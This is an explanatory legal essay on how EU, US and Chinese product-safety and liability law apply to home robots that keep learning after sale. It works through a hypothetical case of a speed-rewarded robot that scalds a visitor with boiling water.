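It is unclear whether the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers home robots. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive covers them. The preamble gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi, which counts as radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi is also radio equipment, so it is excluded if it counts as a "household appliance", a term the regulation does not define.

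The European Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive described household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and did not include electric gardening machines. A humanoid sold to load dishwashers fits that description fairly well. But the exclusion of household appliances from machinery law suits machines that stay in one place, and the Machinery Regulation deals much better with the risks of a 30 kg robot that walks around people.

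Which safety law applies to a robot may also depend on the customer. A robot built for a cleaning company is not an appliance for domestic use, even if it cleans the same kitchens as a nearly identical household robot.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a machine that learns

If the Machinery Regulation does apply, the European Union requires the following for machines with self-evolving behaviour:

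1. Before the sale, the manufacturer must assess hazards that it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.
2. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space".
3. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
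4. The machine must be able to record how its safety software makes decisions, and those records must last for one year. A log of safety software versions must last for five.
5. Where relevant, the machine must tell people what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.
6. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The second rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. A welding robot has one task and a fixed reach, but a manufacturer could define a home robot's task as "household chores" and its space as "the home", which would rule out very little. A more useful definition would list the chores and set separate limits for dangerous ones, such as carrying boiling water.

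The one-year record covers only software that performs a safety function, so manufacturers could comply without keeping a history of what the rest of the robot learned. The records are also only for showing national authorities that the machine complies. This law gives residents no right to see them to find out why a robot changed.

Mobile machines that work without an operator must also, where relevant, have a function that lets a supervisor watch from a distance, receive alerts, and stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when that function is off. In a home, the supervisor could perhaps be a resident with a phone. If the supervisor were a company employee, the rule would require the household to let a stranger see the robot's surroundings whenever it worked.

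The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" either. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate over the term among AI practitioners and lawyers. The term clearly covers a robot whose neural network updates every night. It probably also covers a robot that only adds notes to its memory, because its behaviour changes even though its network does not.

A frozen neural network is harder to classify. According to the preamble, the rules on outside assessment do not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour step by step.

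Official guidance has not settled this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an EU expert group endorsed four draft chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026. One covers control systems, but only the five-year log and protection against attacks and outside influences. The group drafting the guide had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. Even when finished, the guide will not be legally binding.

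### Outside assessment covers only learning safety systems

In the European Union, manufacturers can certify most machines themselves. The law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, when a system with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A safety function, such as stopping a robot's arm when the robot recognises a toddler, protects people from a risk.

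The manufacturer can choose whether the notified body examines a sample of the design, approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examines each unit separately. Examining every unit of a mass-produced robot would be expensive and would reveal little about what each one learned later.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance that the assessors share, confirms that the notified body has to assess only the embedded learning system, not the rest of the robot. A policy that learns to carry pans is there to do chores, so it would normally fall outside the assessment, even though it determines how fast the robot moves boiling water.

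The rules give manufacturers a reason to leave learning out of their safety systems. A people-detecting sensor with fixed software falls into a less strict category if a company sells it as a separate safety component. According to minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers can certify products in that category themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance.

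This incentive is partly useful, because fixed limits are a good basis for safety. But it might also lead a manufacturer to leave out a learned safety layer that would prevent accidents, to avoid an outside assessment.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act has two rules specifically for systems that keep learning after sale, and both apply only to high-risk systems. Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that result. The robot that trained on recordings of its own door-slamming is a simple example of such a loop. Article 43(4) covers changes the manufacturer planned before the first assessment.

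An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or itself a product, under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's first annex, and if that law requires an outside assessment of the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirmed that a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This could include a pan-carrying policy, but the policy would be high-risk only if the listed law also required an outside assessment of the robot.

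The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so most of the Act no longer applies to machinery directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, describes this move as a late amendment that was long contentious.

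Articles 15(4) and 43(4) therefore do not apply directly to a home robot that is high-risk because of the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to that regulation by August 2028 that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15(4), and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, but Article 43 is not on the list of provisions to carry over.

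The Machinery Regulation may apply without these additions from January 2027 to August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, but that its safety requirements still apply in full.

A robot that counts as a household appliance could avoid nearly all of this. The AI Act still applies directly to high-risk systems under the Radio Equipment Directive, but manufacturers can certify the health and safety of radio equipment themselves. Under the Omnibus, a product also does not become high-risk just because it needs an outside assessment for radio interference.

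| | If the robot is machinery | If it is a household appliance with Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety law | Machinery Regulation | Radio Equipment Directive |
| Rules written for machines that learn | Yes | None in the main safety law |
| Outside assessment of a learning safety system | Required | Not normally required |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Mostly through new machinery rules, by August 2028 | Probably none |

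A robot of either kind could still be high-risk because the AI Act separately lists systems intended to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. If a manufacturer designed a robot to infer from a resident's face that they were upset, the Act's full duties would apply from 2 December 2027, including both rules on continued learning. A robot that only detected a smile, without inferring an emotion from it, would not be high-risk on this ground.

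The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives people some protection from unsafe appliances. When the nature of a product requires it, a safety assessment must take into account the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". This rule applies to a learning robot whether or not the robot counts as machinery, but only for risks that more specific EU safety laws do not cover. The regulation sets no detailed limits on movement and does not require an outside assessor.

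### Certifying a robot that will change

A common objection to certification is that it assumes fixed behaviour. An assessor examines a product once, and the certificate then covers products of the same design. Under the Machinery Regulation, a certificate from a design examination lasts up to five years. A robot that updated every week would go through about 260 versions in five years, and the assessor would have examined only the first.

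Lawmakers have let manufacturers plan changes in advance. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. A change from continued learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment.

The European Union's machinery rules reach a similar result through their definition of a substantial modification. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, which must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Few learned changes would meet all these conditions. Even an unplanned habit of slamming doors might not qualify if engineers could correct it by retraining the robot.

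The plan therefore needs to be specific. "The robot will improve at kitchen tasks" would allow almost any change, including carrying boiling water twice as fast. A useful plan would state what may change and within what range, for example that the robot may learn new routes and grips but may never carry hot liquid faster than 0.4 m/s. It would also specify the tests each update must pass and how to undo an update. An assessor could then check the limits and the testing process without examining 260 versions.

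The US Food and Drug Administration already approves plans for future changes to medical devices. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This is good evidence that regulators can assess planned changes, but medical device manufacturers usually test each update centrally, which is much harder to do for robots that learn separately in each home.

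### A visitor scalded by a faster robot

Suppose a family in the EU buys a new robot in March 2027. Its manufacturer sells it as safe around people, and at first it carries full pans at 0.4 m/s. The robot practises in the family's kitchen with a reward for speed, and by June it carries full pans at 0.8 m/s. In July a visitor steps out from behind the fridge door. The robot brakes hard, and boiling water spills onto the visitor's arm.

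Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. If the robot slows gently at 1 m/s², it needs 8 cm to stop from 0.4 m/s and 32 cm from 0.8 m/s. To stop from the higher speed within 8 cm, it has to brake four times as hard, which tilts the water by about 22° instead of 6°, ignoring sloshing. The robot can still avoid touching anyone after the change, but it is much more likely to spill.

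The manufacturer had to foresee that the robot might scald someone. It chose to reward speed, so faster carrying was an intended development, and anyone could predict the danger of carrying hot pans faster. If the Machinery Regulation applies, the manufacturer should have covered this danger in its risk assessment before the sale, a duty the family did not have.

The robot probably didn't break the rule on task and movement space, since it was doing a normal chore in its usual place. The ban on hazardous changes to settings or rules is more relevant, but the manufacturer might argue that a movement learned by a neural network is neither. The wording allows this argument, although accepting it would defeat much of the purpose of the ban, which expressly includes the learning phase. The European Union also requires that nothing a machine holds should fall or be ejected, which arguably covers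 water thrown from a pan.

The manufacturer had to make the robot record the decisions of any software-based safety system. These records might show whether the robot detected the visitor and when it began to brake. The manufacturer is allowed to delete them after a year, but the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to start a claim, counted from when they knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was liable. The visitor should therefore ask for the records early. The manufacturer would also be wise to keep each version of the pan-carrying policy, even if the law does not require it.

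The manufacturer also had to make it possible to correct the robot at any time. Once it has reason to believe that its robots do not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them, and inform the authorities if the robots endanger people. Other robots with the same reward may have learned the same habit, so repairing one family's robot would not be enough. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, the manufacturer must also report an accident that causes serious injury.

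The manufacturer would probably have to pay the visitor. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The visitor must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

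Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A company that can send the robot updates would find it hard to deny control, but it might argue that learning inside the home, driven by the family's corrections, was outside its control. The new directive's preamble counts against this argument, but no court has yet tested it under the new rules.

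In some countries, the manufacturer could also defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the robot. This defence would be weak here, because researchers have long known that robots rewarded for speed learn to move faster.

Proving a defect in a neural network could be very difficult for the visitor. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. This second presumption would make the claim easier if the robot counts as machinery, because the Machinery Regulation has specific rules on learning. A further presumption can help when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the visitor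 must still show that a defect is likely.

The family could be liable under national law if it was careless, for example by switching off a speed limit or ignoring a warning to keep visitors out of the kitchen. This would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the visitor, although the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the family. The visitor's own carelessness could reduce the compensation. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the visitor can also claim against the importer.

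A family that teaches its robot would not take on the manufacturer's duties, because the machinery rules exempt people who substantially modify a machine for their own private use. This exemption is sensible, since a family cannot carry out a technical risk assessment each time it corrects how the robot holds a pan.

### Standards for personal care robots and robots that balance

The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. It covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servant robots that fetch and carry things, devices that support a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It deals with hazards such as collisions, unstable movement, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot. It does not cover toys, medical devices or industrial robots. A revision in preparation would extend it to service robots in general.

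ISO 13482 has a useful list of hazards for manufacturers, but no established way to certify a robot that rewrites its own policy at home. A test of how hard the arm hits a dummy, or a record of chores done without harm, is weak evidence about later versions of the policy unless a fixed limit on motor force keeps the impact low.

The standard also predates most work on humanoids for the home. The European Union's general rule for a normal stop is to cut the power to the motors once the machine has stopped, which could make a humanoid collapse onto a child. But the regulation allows a monitored stop with the power on when operation requires it, and an emergency stop may trigger a protective movement. A humanoid could therefore crouch or sit down before it loses power.

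In 2025 an international committee was working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance actively on legs or wheels. It covers only industrial robots. It could help engineers define a safe stop, but a standard for homes would have to deal with more. A factory can train its workers and keep visitors away from the machines, while a home may have toddlers, pets and people who cannot move out of the way when a robot falls.

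### The United States and China

The United States relies mainly on general product law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products, and companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard. But the agency does not approve home robots before sale. Voluntary standards such as UL 3300, which covers consumer and service robots, partly make up for this.

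Compensation depends on state law, and courts in many states judge whether a product is defective by its condition when it was sold. If a robot scalds a visitor because of a habit it learned after the sale, the visitor might argue that the design was already defective because the manufacturer sold a learning system without limiting how fast it could move hot liquids. The visitor could also argue that the manufacturer carelessly released a bad update or failed to warn people about a known danger. These arguments could succeed, but they depend more on the state and the facts than a claim under the new EU directive would.

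China also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Under its Product Quality Law, a producer can escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. This resembles the older EU rule and could cause similar problems for people harmed by something a robot learned after it was sold. However, the Civil Code requires producers that discover a defect after sale to take measures such as warnings or recalls, and makes them liable for further harm if they fail to act promptly.

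China's industry ministry has treated humanoid robots as a strategic industry since 2023, when it published plans that included safety standards. China combines general liability law with standards that the state helps to organise. The new EU directive deals with continued learning more directly than the general liability rules of either China or the United States do.

### Should the law treat a learning robot like a dog?

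Some lawyers and roboticists, including Richard Kelley and colleagues in 2010, have proposed treating robots like domestic animals in liability law. Dogs act by themselves and learn from the people around them, and courts have long dealt with the harm they cause. In France, the owner or user of an animal is generally liable for harm it causes, even if they were not careless. Under the traditional rule in many US states, a dog owner who was not careless is liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous.

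In a non-binding 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. It also distinguished skills that people teach a robot from those that depend strictly on the robot's ability to teach itself.

Holding owners liable would have some advantages. Owners see the robot every day, decide when guests may enter the kitchen, and may encourage the robot's bad habits by praising them. Liability would give owners a reason to be careful. It would also let an injured visitor claim against someone nearby, who often has home insurance, instead of a company that may be on another continent.

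But a robot's manufacturer has far more control than a dog breeder. Unlike a breeder, the manufacturer can choose the reward function, inspect the robot's memory and restore last month's version of its software. It also decides what the robot can learn and which limits the robot can never change, and it may send an update overnight. The scalded visitor's injury came mainly from a reward for speed that the family did not choose and probably could not see.

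The traditional dog rule, which makes liability depend on what the owner knew, would also work badly with frequent updates. An owner might know that last week's version rushed with pans but not whether the new one does. A robot that changed often enough could keep injuring people before anyone had reason to think the current version dangerous. Holding owners liable regardless of what they knew would make them pay for faults that only the manufacturer could find and fix.

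The manufacturer can also prevent the same accident in many homes at once. If 10,000 robots might learn to rush with hot pans, one speed limit in the shared software could keep them all from doing so. Without it, 10,000 families would each have to notice the habit themselves, perhaps before any of them had seen a spill.

Comparing robots with animals is more useful for deciding what an owner should do than for deciding who pays for a design fault. An owner who knows their dog snaps at children should keep them apart, and an owner who sees their robot rushing with boiling water should stop it, keep people away and report the problem. An owner who ignores the danger can reasonably be made to bear part of the cost, but their neglect is no reason to release the manufacturer that taught the robot to hurry from liability.
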